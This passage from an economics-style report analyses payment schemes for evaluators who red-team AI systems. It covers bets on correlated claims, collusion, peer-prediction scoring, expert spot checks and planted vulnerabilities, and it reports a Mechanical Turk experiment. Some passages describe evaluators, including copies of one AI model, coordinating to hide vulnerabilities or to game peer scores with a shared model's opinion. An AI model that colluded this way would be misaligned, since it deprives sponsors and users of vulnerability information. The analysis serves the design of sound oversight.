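| 0.80 | $12,667 | −$667 | $6,000 |
| 0.75 | $14,000 | −$2,000 | $6,400 |
| 0.70 | $16,000 | −$4,000 | $7,000 |
| 0.65 | $19,333 | −$7,333 | $8,000 |
| 0.60 | $26,000 | −$14,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.55 | $46,000 | −$34,000 | $16,000 |

Protection down to 0.7 is fairly cheap. Protection down to 0.6 uses up everything the bet saves over the flat bounty.

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* addresses the general problem by giving each type a set of possible beliefs and looking for contracts that work for every belief in the set. Full extraction is still possible with a little uncertainty, but not with too much. However, "full extraction" is weaker here, requiring only that each type earn no rent under at least one of its possible beliefs. The contract in the last row of the table meets this definition even though it costs $6,000 more per finding than the flat bounty.

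If the types' sets of beliefs overlap, the sponsor may have to give up the bet. Suppose low types put the chance that the other finder makes a high claim between 20% and 60%, and high types put it between 40% and 80%. Each type must value its own contract at least as much as the other under every belief it might hold, so the two contracts must be worth the same under every belief from 40% to 60%. Only identical contracts meet that requirement, so the sponsor must offer everyone the same one. If the sponsor's own estimate of the odds also falls within the high types' range, the cheapest single contract that buys every finding is a fixed payment of $10,000.

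### Different values, same beliefs

*Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* credits a more basic objection to a 2004 paper by Neeman. No bet can separate the two finders mentioned earlier, who have the same beliefs but differ in whether they mind upsetting the developer. Suppose neither has a private buyer, and one would accept $2,000 for a report while the reluctant one wants $6,000. To get both reports, the sponsor has to pay each finder $6,000. A sponsor that values a report at $15,000 does better to offer $2,000 and lose the reluctant finders, unless they make up more than about 31% of those without a buyer.

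Economists disagree about whether such cases are exceptional. Crémer and McLean's condition holds for almost all beliefs if the number of types is fixed. But Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, allowed mixtures of models and concluded that full extraction is generically impossible. Suppose a sponsor is 99% sure of a model in which evaluators' beliefs reveal their values, and gives 1% to a model in which they don't. The mixture still contains the evaluators from the second model, so the sponsor can't extract everything. The same is true if the second model has any other positive weight.

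*On the genericity of full surplus extraction in mechanism design* (Barelli, 2009) objected that the two results are not comparable, because Crémer and McLean did not allow mixtures. It found that extraction is generically impossible even without mixtures if the number of types can vary. *Genericity and Robustness of Full Surplus Extraction* (Chen and Xiong, 2013) then showed that full extraction is generically possible in a topological sense, even in a space that includes every belief people might have about one another's beliefs. The proof relies on a robustness property: if a suitable mechanism extracts nearly everything under one set of odds, it also does so under all sufficiently similar odds.

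These results can all be true because "generic" has more than one meaning. Suppose every fraction between 0 and 1 has a tiny interval around it, and the intervals shrink so fast that their total length is below 0.01. The intervals come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, so together they are large in the topological sense, but a number drawn at random has less than a 1% chance of landing in one. A sponsor can't use either meaning to work out how likely its own evaluators are to satisfy the condition. It would learn more by asking whether they have reasons to stay silent, such as keeping the developer's goodwill, that are unrelated to what anyone else would be paid.

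### What evaluators learn from being paid

Evaluators who work under the same contract for a long time can also learn the odds from their payments. Doval and Smolin (2026), in *Calibrated Mechanism Design*, give the example of a seller who knows whether demand is high or low. The buyer values the good at 1 or ½, and a value of 1 has probability 2/3 when demand is high and 1/3 when it is low. The seller gives the good away when demand is low and charges 1.5 when it is high. A buyer with value 1 expects to pay 1 and a buyer with value ½ expects to pay ½, so the seller takes the whole surplus. But if demand never changes, the buyer knows what it is after one purchase, and from then on takes the good for free if demand is low and doesn't buy if it is high.

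Doval and Smolin therefore require a mechanism to stay incentive compatible and acceptable given everything its repeated use reveals. If the hidden state doesn't directly affect what people want, the designer can do no better than to disclose the state and use the best mechanism for it, and full extraction fails.

The same could happen in a standing bounty programme. Suppose the brokers' market is equally likely to be hot or cold, and 89% of evaluators have a $10,000 offer when it is hot and 11% when it is cold. Offers are otherwise independent. Two evaluators' offers then match 80% of the time, as in the original example. An evaluator that keeps winning the bet will work out that the market is hot. Its own value then no longer helps it predict the other evaluator's, and if its value is low, it expects about $11,160 from claiming a high one. In a market known to be cold, an evaluator with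 a real $10,000 offer expects about $840 from the bet and sells elsewhere.

A sponsor that can observe the brokers' market can more simply post a flat bounty of $10,000 when the market is hot and $2,000 when it is cold. If it values a report at $15,000, it earns about $8,270 per finding, compared with $9,000 under the bet and $6,500 under the best flat bounty that doesn't change with the market. It misses about 6% of findings.

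Doval and Smolin's result applies to an infinitely patient participant and a fixed state. The sponsor can make more use of the bet when a researcher reports only once or the market moves between reports. Basing each payment on an evaluator's whole history of claims would not restore full extraction in settings like this one, where the sponsor can adjust payments freely.

### When both evaluators always claim the high value

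If both evaluators always claim $10,000 in the original bet with q = 0.8, each receives $12,667 for every finding, compared with an average of $6,000 if both are honest. Neither gains by deviating, because a finder who claims $2,000 gets only $2,000. Both types are better off than under honesty, and the sponsor pays more than it would under the flat bounty. The evaluators can reach this outcome without communicating, as long as each expects the other to claim high.

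A small suspicion may be enough. If a low type thinks that the other finder, when low, lies with probability λ, it expects

2,000 + 10,667λ

from claiming high, which beats honesty for any λ above zero. Higher stakes give honesty a margin. If a high claim earns $13,000 on a match and costs $2,000 otherwise, a low type lies only if λ is above 1/12. With payments of $18,000 and −$22,000, λ has to be above one half. But the larger bet also raises the reward for joint lying to $18,000 each, and no stakes, however large, can push the threshold above three quarters.

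Sponsors probably still need incentive compatibility even if real evaluators don't reason this carefully about each other. *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) studies when a designer can guarantee one particular outcome however people play. In a broad class of models where people misjudge each other's strategies, that outcome must still be incentive compatible. The exceptions are models in which people may overlook a profitable lie, and professional evaluators seem unlikely to do that for long.

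The sponsor can remove the bad equilibrium by using one finder as a benchmark for the other. It pays the benchmark finder $10,000 whatever that finder claims, and offers the bet only to the other finder. The benchmark finder has no reason to lie, so the other does best by being honest, and the average cost is $8,000. However, the benchmark finder has no reason to tell the truth either, and the other finder would be willing to pay it to claim high.

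### When evaluators can make a deal

Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, analyse such deals between two people who will benefit from a public good and can lower their taxes by understating its value to them. After both have accepted the government's contract, a third party offers them a side contract that coordinates their reports and moves money between them. The third party doesn't know their valuations and can't add money of its own. Laffont and Martimort use it as a stand-in for the trust that builds up through repeated dealings.

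Any positive correlation lets the government extract the entire surplus if people don't collude. If they do, those with high valuations keep some of it, and the government usually provides less of the good than is efficient. As the correlation shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the one for independent valuations, where collusion makes no difference. A weak correlation therefore helps the government little, even if people are risk neutral and have unlimited funds.

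The efficiency of the result depends heavily on whether the colluders know each other's valuations. If their valuations nearly always match but neither knows the other's, the government can threaten to cancel the project whenever their reports differ. The reports rarely differ, so the project is rarely cancelled and the result is close to efficient. If the colluders share their information, the government has to provide the same amount whether one or both report a low valuation.

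The bet has no benefit if the two finders know each other's values and can split the money. They will submit whichever pair of claims brings the highest total, so the sponsor must pay the same total for every pair. It must also divide that total equally, because otherwise one type would imitate the other. High types need $10,000 each, so a sponsor that wants every finding pays $20,000 per pair, the same as under the flat bounty.

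*Robustly Collusion-Proof Implementation* (Che and Kim, 2006) uses the fixed total to protect against collusion. In its introductory example, a buyer needs one of two suppliers, whose costs are independent and equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In an ordinary second-price auction the buyer pays 2/3 on average, but suppliers who collude can push the price to 1. Che and Kim's buyer instead pays 2/3 to the supplier with the higher bid, who must then pay the amount of its own bid to the other supplier to do the job. Because the buyer always pays 2/3, the suppliers can't increase their combined payment by colluding.

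When types are correlated, this method fails for two people, in line with Laffont and Martimort, but generally works for three or more. In a group of exactly three, at least one person must have more than two possible types. This is partly because two people with two types each give the designer fewer payments to choose (8) than equations to satisfy (12). Adding a third person with three types gives the designer 36 payments and 29 equations.

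Che and Kim's equations preserve every expected payment in the original contract, including what a liar would get. A sponsor that only has to deter lies needs less, and three finders with two types each can be enough. In the hot-and-cold market, a high type gives a 70% chance to both other finders being high, 20% to just one and 10% to neither. A low type's odds are the reverse. The sponsor can pay the three a total of $18,000, divided like this:

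| Claims | Each finder who claims $10,000 | Each finder who claims $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Three high | $6,000 | |
| Two high, one low | $32,667 | −$47,333 |
| One high, two low | −$7,333 | $12,667 |
| Three low | | $6,000 |

An honest high type expects $10,000, and a low type expects $2,000 whether it lies or not. The average cost is $6,000 per finding, as under the original bet, and the three finders can't raise it by agreeing on what to claim.

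This contract also illustrates the limits that Che and Kim acknowledge. Evaluators must sign before they collude. All three finders have high values 35% of the time, and if they compared notes before signing in those cases, they would see that they were each about to receive $6,000 for findings worth $10,000. Evaluators must also be risk neutral and able to pay, because an honest low type may owe $47,333. Finally, the coalition must include every evaluator. If two finders agree always to claim high and the third is an honest low type, the third loses $47,333 and the pair collects $65,333. Che and Kim leave open whether a designer can prevent collusion by part of a group when types are correlated, and at what cost.

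### Agreed silence

Evaluators can also agree to hide a vulnerability. In the earlier example with a buyer who pays $30,000, the sponsor lowered its bounty to $23,333 by charging an evaluator $10,000 for failing to report a vulnerability that the other demonstrated. If both evaluators find the vulnerability and sell it instead of reporting it, neither owes the $10,000, and each makes $6,667 more than by reporting. No one has to enforce the agreement, because an evaluator who expects the other to stay silent earns more by staying silent too.

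The sponsor can make betraying the other evaluator profitable by offering $33,000 to an evaluator who alone demonstrates the vulnerability and $18,500 each if both do. A finder who expects the other to be honest still expects $23,333 from reporting, so the average cost is the same. But a finder who expects the other to stay silent now earns $3,000 more by reporting than by selling. Two firms that trust each other can still gain by both selling. A lone finder also has a reason to share its finding with the other evaluator, because their combined pay rises from $23,000 to $37,000 if both demonstrate the vulnerability.

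How much evaluators trust each other depends on how they are connected. Those who know each other and expect to work together again can punish a partner who breaks an agreement. Laffont and Martimort's third party represents this situation. If a regulator is the sponsor, collusion may be harder to prevent among evaluators who serve the same developer, because the developer can propose that they stay silent and reward them with future contracts. The collusion models assume that no outsider adds money.

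Two evaluators who run the same underlying AI model may not need an agreement to collude. Each can guess from its own results what the other has found, so they resemble colluders who share their information. If they also let the model decide what to report, its copies may make the same choice for both. Each evaluator then chooses roughly between both being honest and both being silent, but the sponsor's payments only deter an evaluator from staying silent while the other is honest.

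### What the defences give up

A sponsor can make side payments harder to arrange by keeping secret which evaluators it compares, although firms in a small field may guess. But evaluators then can't check that the comparison was genuine, which matters because the sponsor profits from each mismatch it reports. Secrecy also doesn't stop coordination among evaluators who always claim high or among copies of one AI model, since neither needs to know who the partner is.

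Random pairing from a large pool makes it unlikely that colluding evaluators are paired with each other. In a pool of 25, a member of a two-person ring is paired with the other member one time in 24. With the $13,000 and −$2,000 payments, a low type gains by lying only if the chance of being paired with a fellow member is above one in twelve, so a ring in this pool needs at least four members to profit. But random partners probably have less in common, so the sponsor needs a larger bet. The evaluators whose claims reveal most about each other share brokers, clients and tools, and they are also the most likely to know each other.

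The flat bounty costs $4,000 more per finding than the original bet does with honest finders. In return, the sponsor doesn't need to estimate q, and evaluators gain nothing by coordinating their claims. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely joint lying is. If finders are either all honest or all claim high, the original bet costs $6,000 per finding in the first case and $12,667 in the second, so it is cheaper on average than the flat bounty unless joint lying is more than 60% likely. Protecting against a wrong estimate of q with the contract that is safe down to q = 0.7 raises these costs to $7,000 and $16,000, which lowers the threshold to one third.

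When evaluators jointly overclaim, the sponsor loses only money, since it still receives every finding. The case for a simple bounty is stronger when they might agree to stay silent, because the sponsor then doesn't learn about the vulnerabilities. Such a bounty pays every finder $30,000, whatever the others report. It costs an average of $9,000 per evaluator instead of $6,000, but it leaves two finders nothing to gain by agreeing to sell.

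## Theory: reports that nobody can check

An evaluator can demonstrate a jailbreak, but it can't demonstrate that the jailbreak would greatly help a criminal, or that a search that found nothing was thorough. To reward honesty in reports like these, the sponsor has to compare them with something else, such as a later event, another evaluator's opinion, or a test whose answer it already knows.

### Scoring a forecast against a later event

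If an event will eventually settle the question, the sponsor can use a proper scoring rule, under which an evaluator earns the most on average by forecasting honestly. Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that criminals will use a particular jailbreak within a year, and the sponsor pays $1,000 times the probability that the evaluator gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecast earns 0.3 × 300 + 0.7 × 700 = $580 on average. A forecast of 0% earns $700 on average, so the evaluator has an incentive to overstate its certainty.

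The quadratic score described earlier avoids this problem. With its penalty doubled, and x again equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a forecast of m scores

1 − 2(m − x)².

For an evaluator whose true belief is p, the average score is

1 − 2p(1 − p) − 2(m − p)².

The forecast affects only the last term, so the evaluator does best by reporting p, which makes that term zero. Because the loss depends on the square of the error, small lies add little to it. Shifting a forecast by 30 percentage points adds 0.18 to the loss, but shifting it by 10 adds only 0.02.

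Often, no later event shows how severe a vulnerability was. The developer may patch it before anyone uses it, and criminals don't publish their methods. Peer prediction instead scores each evaluator's report against another evaluator's report. Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, credit Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) with adapting scoring rules to online reviews in this way. Miller and colleagues proved that a website can pay reviewers so that each one does best by being honest if the others are honest, and that the payments can also cover the effort of writing a review.

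### Scoring a rating against another evaluator's rating

Suppose two evaluators each rate the same vulnerability as mild or severe. Both judge it severe with probability 0.04, each judges it severe alone with probability 0.06, and neither does with probability 0.84. Each evaluator therefore judges it severe with probability 0.10. An evaluator who judges it severe puts the probability that the other agrees at 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. An evaluator who judges it mild puts the probability that the other judges it severe at 0.06/0.90, or about 0.07.

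The obvious contract, which pays the two evaluators for agreeing, would suppress reports of severe cases, the reports the sponsor most needs. Severe cases are rare, so an evaluator who judges a case severe should still expect the other to disagree. Its chance of matching the other is 0.4 if it honestly reports severe and 0.6 if it reports mild.

A quadratic score restores honesty. The sponsor converts each rating into the forecast that an honest evaluator would make, 0.4 for severe and 0.07 for mild, and scores that forecast against the other evaluator's rating:

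| Evaluator's rating | Other says severe | Other says mild |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Mild | −0.74 | 0.99 |

An evaluator who judges a case severe now expects to earn 0.52 by reporting it as severe and about 0.30 by reporting it as mild. One who judges it mild expects to earn about 0.88 by reporting it as mild and 0.65 by falsely reporting it as severe.

When both evaluators report honestly, each earns 0.84 on average. But if both always say "mild", each earns about 0.99 without looking at the case. Neither gains by deviating, so this is also an equilibrium, and both prefer it. The sponsor then pays for ratings that contain no information, which is worse for it than the joint overclaiming of reservation values described earlier, where it paid too much but still received the findings.

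### The cheapest payments that keep ratings honest

Other payments can get honest ratings for less money than the scores in the table. Jurca and Faltings minimise the average payment to an honest reporter, on the conditions that honesty earns more than lying by a chosen margin and that no payment is negative. This is a linear programme, because the average payment and the conditions are all weighted sums of the payments. They prove that the solution pays only when the reports are unanimous.

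In the severity example, let a be the payment when both evaluators say severe and b the payment when both say mild. For a margin of $100, the payments must satisfy

0.4a − 0.6b = 100 (for an evaluator who judges the case severe)

0.933b − 0.067a = 100 (for an evaluator who judges it mild)

The solution is a = $460 and b = $140, at an average cost of $136 per rating. Paying for agreement works if agreement on the rare rating pays much more. If the sponsor instead scaled the quadratic score to give the same margin, and raised every payment until none was negative, a rating would cost about $712. Most of that money depends only on what the other evaluator says, so it gives an evaluator no extra reason to be honest, and removing it leaves exactly the $460 and $140 payments.

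The cheaper contract makes collusion more attractive, since evaluators who always report "severe" collect $460 each time. With two evaluators and two grades, no contract of this kind can remove the incentive to collude. An honest pair sometimes earns $460, sometimes $140 and sometimes nothing, so its average is always lower than that of a pair that always gives the better-paid rating.

If there are at least four evaluators, the sponsor can stop rewarding unanimity. Jurca and Faltings propose paying an evaluator when all but one of the others agree with it. In a group of four, the sponsor pays an evaluator if exactly two of the other three give the same report. If the other three are unanimous, the sponsor makes a small payment to an evaluator who contradicts them. Honesty is then the only equilibrium in which all four follow the same fixed rule. This version does not stop evaluators who follow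 different rules. If all the evaluators can share their earnings, no contract will work, because they will send whichever reports earn the group the most.

### Subtracting agreement that requires no effort

*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) builds on a different fix, from Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), which needs only two evaluators but at least three cases. An evaluator earns 1 if its rating of a shared case matches the other's, and loses 1 if its rating of a second case matches the other's rating of a third. The evaluators don't know in advance which cases the sponsor will use for which comparison.

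In the example, two honest evaluators give matching reports 88% of the time when they review the same case. Their reports on unrelated cases match 82% of the time, because most cases are mild. Honest evaluators therefore earn 0.88 − 0.82 = 0.06 on average. Two evaluators who always report "mild" match every time in both comparisons, so they earn zero.

The subtraction also corrects the incentive to report a severe case as mild. If an evaluator judges a case severe and reports it as severe, the chance of a match is 0.4 on that case and 0.1 on an unrelated case, a difference of 0.3. If it reports the case as mild, the chances are 0.6 and 0.9, a difference of −0.3.

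The average score is only 0.06, so if judging a case carefully costs an evaluator $300, the sponsor must multiply the score by $5,000 to cover it. On a single case, an honest evaluator then gains $5,000 about 16% of the time, loses $5,000 about 10% of the time, and otherwise gets nothing. Averaging over many pairs of unrelated cases reduces the effect of luck, but a sponsor with only a handful of vulnerabilities to rate can't do this.

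More than two grades cause a further problem. Suppose the evaluators use three, with these probabilities for each pair of judgements:

| | Other judges mild | Other judges moderate | Other judges severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges mild | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Judges moderate | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Judges severe | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Evaluators who both report honestly earn about 0.24 per shared case. If both report "moderate" whenever they judge a case moderate or severe, they earn 0.28. Evaluators gain by merging neighbouring grades because those grades tend to occur together.

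Shnayder and colleagues looked for this pattern in 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave each other's work. Simple matching was safe for only about a third of the questions with three grades, and for none of those with more. Their alternative, Correlated Agreement, counts two grades as a match if one evaluator giving the first makes the other more likely than usual to give the second. In the example, moderate and severe then count as a match, so evaluators earn 0.28 whether they report honestly or merge the two grades. The sponsor therefore has to rely on evaluators choosing honesty when it makes no difference to their pay. For about half of the course questions, the method could not distinguish between some of the grades.

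The same approach can score reports of finding nothing, if two evaluators test several systems. In the earlier example, where each evaluator finds a vulnerability 30% of the time and both do 20% of the time, honest testing earns an average score of 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. The score must be multiplied by about $27,300 to cover the $6,000 cost of testing. This contract costs the same on average as the pure bounty, but an honest evaluator would owe $27,300 about 12% of the time. Since evaluators can prove the vulnerabilities they find, the bounty is the better contract, and peer scores are more useful for reports of severity.

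### Shortcuts that evaluators share

Evaluators can avoid the work even if they vary their reports. Suppose both can see at a glance whether the system's answer to a jailbreak names a chemical. One answer in ten does, and this has nothing to do with severity. If both evaluators call exactly those answers severe, they always agree on shared cases and agree 82% of the time on unrelated ones. Each earns 0.18, three times what they would earn by reporting honestly, and saves the $300 of effort.

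*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no scoring method can rule this out if it bases pay only on the evaluators' reports and doesn't require the sponsor to know in advance how honest judgements are distributed. For any such method, there are situations in which all the evaluators would rather report a shared signal that takes no effort to observe than a judgement that takes effort to make. The paper's example is students who grade essays by length and formatting. The sponsor sees only the ratings and can't tell from them which signal the evaluators used.

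Evaluators of AI systems may have a particularly good shortcut. Two firms can ask the same language model for a first opinion on severity, both submit that opinion, and agree nearly every time.

### Evaluators who care what the sponsor decides

Peer prediction also assumes that evaluators care about what they report only because it affects their pay. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who wants to send customers to a particular restaurant, a motive the theory excludes. An evaluator who hopes for more work from a developer has a similar motive, since a high severity rating might delay the developer's release.

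Wüthrich, York and Parkes study this conflict in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, for forecasts that can later be checked against what happens. Suppose the sponsor pays the evaluator $5,000 times the quadratic score for a forecast of whether criminals will use a jailbreak. The evaluator believes the chance is 30%, but each percentage point it takes off the forecast earns it $20 worth of the developer's goodwill. Its best choice is to report 20%, which earns it $200 of goodwill and lowers its expected payment from the sponsor by $100. If the sponsor pays $10,000 times the score instead, the evaluator takes off five points rather than ten.

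However much the sponsor pays, evaluators will still distort their forecasts somewhat, because a small misreport barely reduces their expected payment. Wüthrich and colleagues prove this for any payment rule with a finite budget, as long as the forecasts influence the decision. The distortion grows in proportion to the evaluators' total stake divided by the budget. Wüthrich and colleagues suggest concentrating the payments where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast. If a sponsor's response changes mainly as the forecast moves from 20% to 40%, accuracy in that range should earn the most.

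Their formula also implies that consulting more people reduces the distortion, even on the same budget, as long as the total stake stays the same. If every additional evaluator also wants work from the developer, the total stake grows with the number of evaluators and the benefit disappears.

Bribes are easier to deter. In one version of the model, a construction company wants a city to spend more on flood defences. It offers experts a share of whatever the city spends, so it also pays for spending that would have happened anyway. If the experts earn enough for accuracy, the bribe changes their forecasts so little that the company would lose money on it. But an AI developer that could guess the honest forecast might offer to pay only for changes from it, and small bribes would then be worthwhile again.

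A sponsor that needs evaluators only to choose between mild and severe can protect itself with a finite margin, provided that their underlying judgements are also of just two kinds. If an evaluator gains $2,000 by saying mild, a margin of $2,000 in the linear programme is enough, at an average cost of $2,720 per rating. The sponsor can pay much less if it knows which rating the evaluator is biased towards. Here, an evaluator who judges a case mild already has a reason to say so, so only the severe rating needs a reward. Paying $5,000 when both evaluators say severe, and nothing otherwise, costs an average of $200. This scheme still fails if each evaluator expects the other to say mild regardless, because then neither expects to earn the $5,000.

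### Having experts check some of the ratings

The sponsor can avoid relying on evaluators' expectations of each other by having trusted experts rate some cases. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple scheme in which experts check each report with some probability. The sponsor scores the checked reports against the experts' ratings and pays a flat amount for the rest. Evaluators who know they might be checked don't need to guess what the others will do. The minimum checking probability is

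cost of careful judgement ÷ (expected score if careful − expected score if careless),

where the scores are those for a checked report.

In the severity example, suppose that a tenth of the cases are severe and that experts always rate correctly. The example's probabilities then fit evaluators who recognise about 62% of severe cases, mistake about 4% of mild ones for severe, and make their errors independently. Under the Dasgupta and Ghosh method, a careful evaluator scored against an expert earns about 0.104 per checked case, and a careless one earns zero. If the sponsor multiplies the score by $10,000, it must check 29% of the cases to make $300 of effort worthwhile for the evaluator. If experts charge $2,000 per case, these checks add an average of about $580 to the cost of each rating. A multiplier of $50,000 reduces the share of cases checked to 6% and the added cost to about $115.

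With the higher multiplier, an evaluator could lose $50,000 on one case. If pay can't be negative, the sponsor can use only rewards, which raises its average payment per rating from $300 to about $820, whatever share of the cases it checks. A sponsor that checks 10% would have to pay about $52,000 for correctly rating a checked severe case and about $5,800 for a checked mild one. Including the experts' fees, each rating costs about $1,020.

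Gao and colleagues found that replacing the flat pay for unchecked ratings with a peer score never reduces the number of checks needed, for any of the published methods they examined. In the example, suppose the sponsor pays $5,000 times the peer score on unchecked cases and keeps the $10,000 multiplier on checked ones. Evaluators who use the named-chemical shortcut then earn $900 on each unchecked case, and the sponsor has to check 55% of the cases before honesty pays better than the shortcut, compared with 29% under flat pay. The peer score rewards evaluators for agreeing with the group, so the checks have to outweigh that reward as well as the cost of effort.

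*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is more favourable to peer scores. It rates a scoring method by the share of cases that experts would have to check to motivate people equally well. In its simulation, 50 people each rated 50 of 500 items, and their pay depended on how their scores ranked. When the raters worked fairly hard, Correlated Agreement motivated them as well as expert checks of slightly under half of the items, and paying for simple agreement did as well as checks of more than 60%. When the raters made little effort, peer scores were equivalent to far fewer expert checks, because the ratings used for comparison were mostly noise.

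Simple agreement did surprisingly well, given that it fails in the severity example. One reason is that Xu and colleagues assume everyone honestly reports what they see, so their simulation measures only the incentive to work. Another is that the simulation had four possible answers, each correct for between 20% and 32% of items. When no answer is rare, a rater has less reason to replace what they saw with a more common answer.

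Xu and colleagues also explain why their conclusion differs from Gao and colleagues'. Gao and colleagues fix the size of the payments, although a sponsor could raise them and check less. They also assume that people who make no effort all see the same free signal, whereas the simulated raters who made no effort guessed independently. Xu and colleagues accept that shared signals are common in practice, as when people judge a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound.

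A peer score may therefore replace many expert checks or none, depending on whether evaluators share a shortcut. A sponsor can investigate this by having experts rate an initial sample. If evaluators' errors are independent, they should agree with a reliable expert more often than with each other (92% versus 88% in the example). If they agree with each other more often, their errors are probably correlated, and the sponsor should rely on expert checks.

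### Planting vulnerabilities

Expert checks work less well for empty reports, because the expert would have to search the system again. In the earlier example, this would cost another $6,000, and a second search as good as the first would miss a third of the vulnerabilities that the first evaluator hid. The sponsor can instead plant a vulnerability and see whether the evaluator reports it.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* examines how planted bugs can attract more people to a bounty programme. In one example, scaled up to dollars, searching costs each of two people between zero and $10,000. There is a 50% chance that a real bug exists, and if it does, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. The bug is worth $20,000 to the sponsor, which has only $5,000 for prizes. If the sponsor offers the whole budget for the real bug, each person searches with probability 12%. Moving about $1,600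 to a planted bug that every searcher will find raises this to 22%. The chance that someone finds the real bug, if there is one, rises from 12% to 21%, and the sponsor's average gain rises from about $880 to $1,110.

Planting bugs helps most when the budget is small, or when real bugs are valuable and likely to exist. One planted bug is enough, and in the model it should be as easy to find as possible. But searching is a single decision in the model, whereas real evaluators can find the easy bug and stop. A sponsor that wants evidence of a thorough search therefore needs to plant a bug that only a thorough search will find.

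Suppose an evaluator who does the full $6,000 of testing finds a planted vulnerability 90% of the time and a real one 30% of the time, independently. The sponsor can pay $3,333 for the planted vulnerability and $10,000 for a real one. The expected payment then just covers the cost of testing, hiding a finding worth $10,000 gains nothing, and an idle evaluator earns nothing. The average cost is $6,000, the same as under the pure bounty, but an evaluator who finds nothing real will usually still earn something. For the risk-averse evaluator discussed earlier, the prize for the planted vulnerability has to rise to about $4,400, which raises the average cost to about $7,000, compared with the $17,600 the sponsor had to pay without a way to verify the work.

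Under this contract, the sponsor could save $6,667 by falsely claiming that a real vulnerability was planted. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* suggests several ways to prevent this. The sponsor could describe the planted vulnerability to a notary beforehand, or publish a cryptographic commitment, which reveals nothing at the time but later lets the sponsor prove what it planted. A zero-knowledge proof could show at the start that a planted vulnerability exists without revealing where it is, but this is technically demanding.

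Paying the same for planted and real vulnerabilities would remove the temptation to hide one, as long as evaluators can't tell which is which. At $5,000 each, the average cost is still $6,000. If an evaluator finds only one vulnerability, there is a 95% chance that it's the planted one, so hiding it is worth only about $450. If they find both and hide one, it's equally likely to be either, so hiding it is worth $5,000, no more than the prize. But an evaluator who can recognise the planted vulnerability will report it for $5,000 and sell the real one for $10,000, and the report would look to the sponsor like proof of an honest search.

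Under separate prizes, recognising a plant does harm only when the evaluator finds it without a full search. If a shortcut finds the plant 30% of the time, the prize for the plant must rise from $3,333 to $5,000 to keep testing worthwhile, and the average cost rises to $7,500. At 60%, the prize must be $10,000 and the average cost is $12,000.

Evaluators could probably recognise or locate a plant by comparing the test system with a public version that lacks the weakness, or by hearing about it from someone who tested the system earlier. A plant may also look artificial. For example, a single odd phrase might switch off every safeguard, whereas real jailbreaks work unreliably and only on some topics. Developers can insert a bug into ordinary software by editing a few lines, but planting a weakness in a language model may require retraining the model or weakening a filter, which could change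 the system's behaviour elsewhere. The developer must then remove the plant before release, so evaluators will have tested a slightly different system from the one the public gets.

A sponsor could avoid some of these problems by using a real vulnerability that another evaluator has already reported and the developer hasn't yet patched. Because the vulnerability is real, it would look genuine. Leaving it in place for a few more weeks does little harm before the system is released, but exposes users once the system is public. The evaluator who first reported it would also have to keep it secret from the others.

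## Experiments: how people and language models respond to such payments

In theory, peer scores keep evaluators honest as long as each one expects the others to be honest. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people behave that way, in what it calls the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction.

### Workers who learned to agree

About 2,000 US workers took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Most of them played in groups of three or four. In each round, everyone in a group privately received a sweet from the same house, either an M&M or a gummy bear. Half of the houses gave out M&M's 20% of the time, and the other half 70% of the time. Each player then claimed to have received one or the other. The instructions made clear that players could claim either and that nobody could check. Players couldn't talk to each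 other, but they saw a summary of the others' claims after each round.

A game lasted 20 or 30 rounds. Players earned $1.00 plus their average reward, which depended on their own claim and on what the others claimed. Under one of the payment rules, the game compared each player with one randomly chosen member of the group:

| Player's claim | Other claims M&M's | Other claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
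| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player with M&M's expects $0.92 from telling the truth and $0.67 from lying. A player with gummy bears expects $0.90 from telling the truth and $0.57 from lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which players earn $0.91 each on average. But if all the players always claim M&M's, they earn $1.50 each.

A third of the players claimed M&M's throughout, and another third switched to doing so during the game. The share of games in which all three players did this rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 15% of players were honest throughout.

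Gao and colleagues then tried to make this harder. They first paid $1.50 for any match, so that neither sweet was the obvious choice. In 36% of games the players settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and some said afterwards that they had done this deliberately. For groups of four, the experimenters used Jurca and Faltings's remedy, which pays players the most when all but one of the others agree with them. In one version, a player in a unanimous group could gain $0.10 by switching. In the other, honesty paid $0.50 on average and unanimity only $0.15. Both versions stopped players from settling on a unanimous claim but did not make them report honestly.

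In a separate set of 411 single-player games, players received $0.90 per round whatever they claimed. Two thirds of these players were honest throughout.

| Payment rule | Players honest throughout | Games that ended with everyone honest | Average reward | Average reward if all were honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, highest pay for agreeing on M&M's | 15% | 5% | $1.13 | $0.91 |
| Three players, same pay for any match | 32% at the start | Under 4% | $1.05 | $0.98 |
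| Four players, unanimity unstable | 20% | None | $0.87 | $0.90 |
| Four players, unanimity pays little | 16% | None | $0.57 | $0.50 |
| One player, flat pay | 67% | Not applicable | $0.90 | $0.90 |

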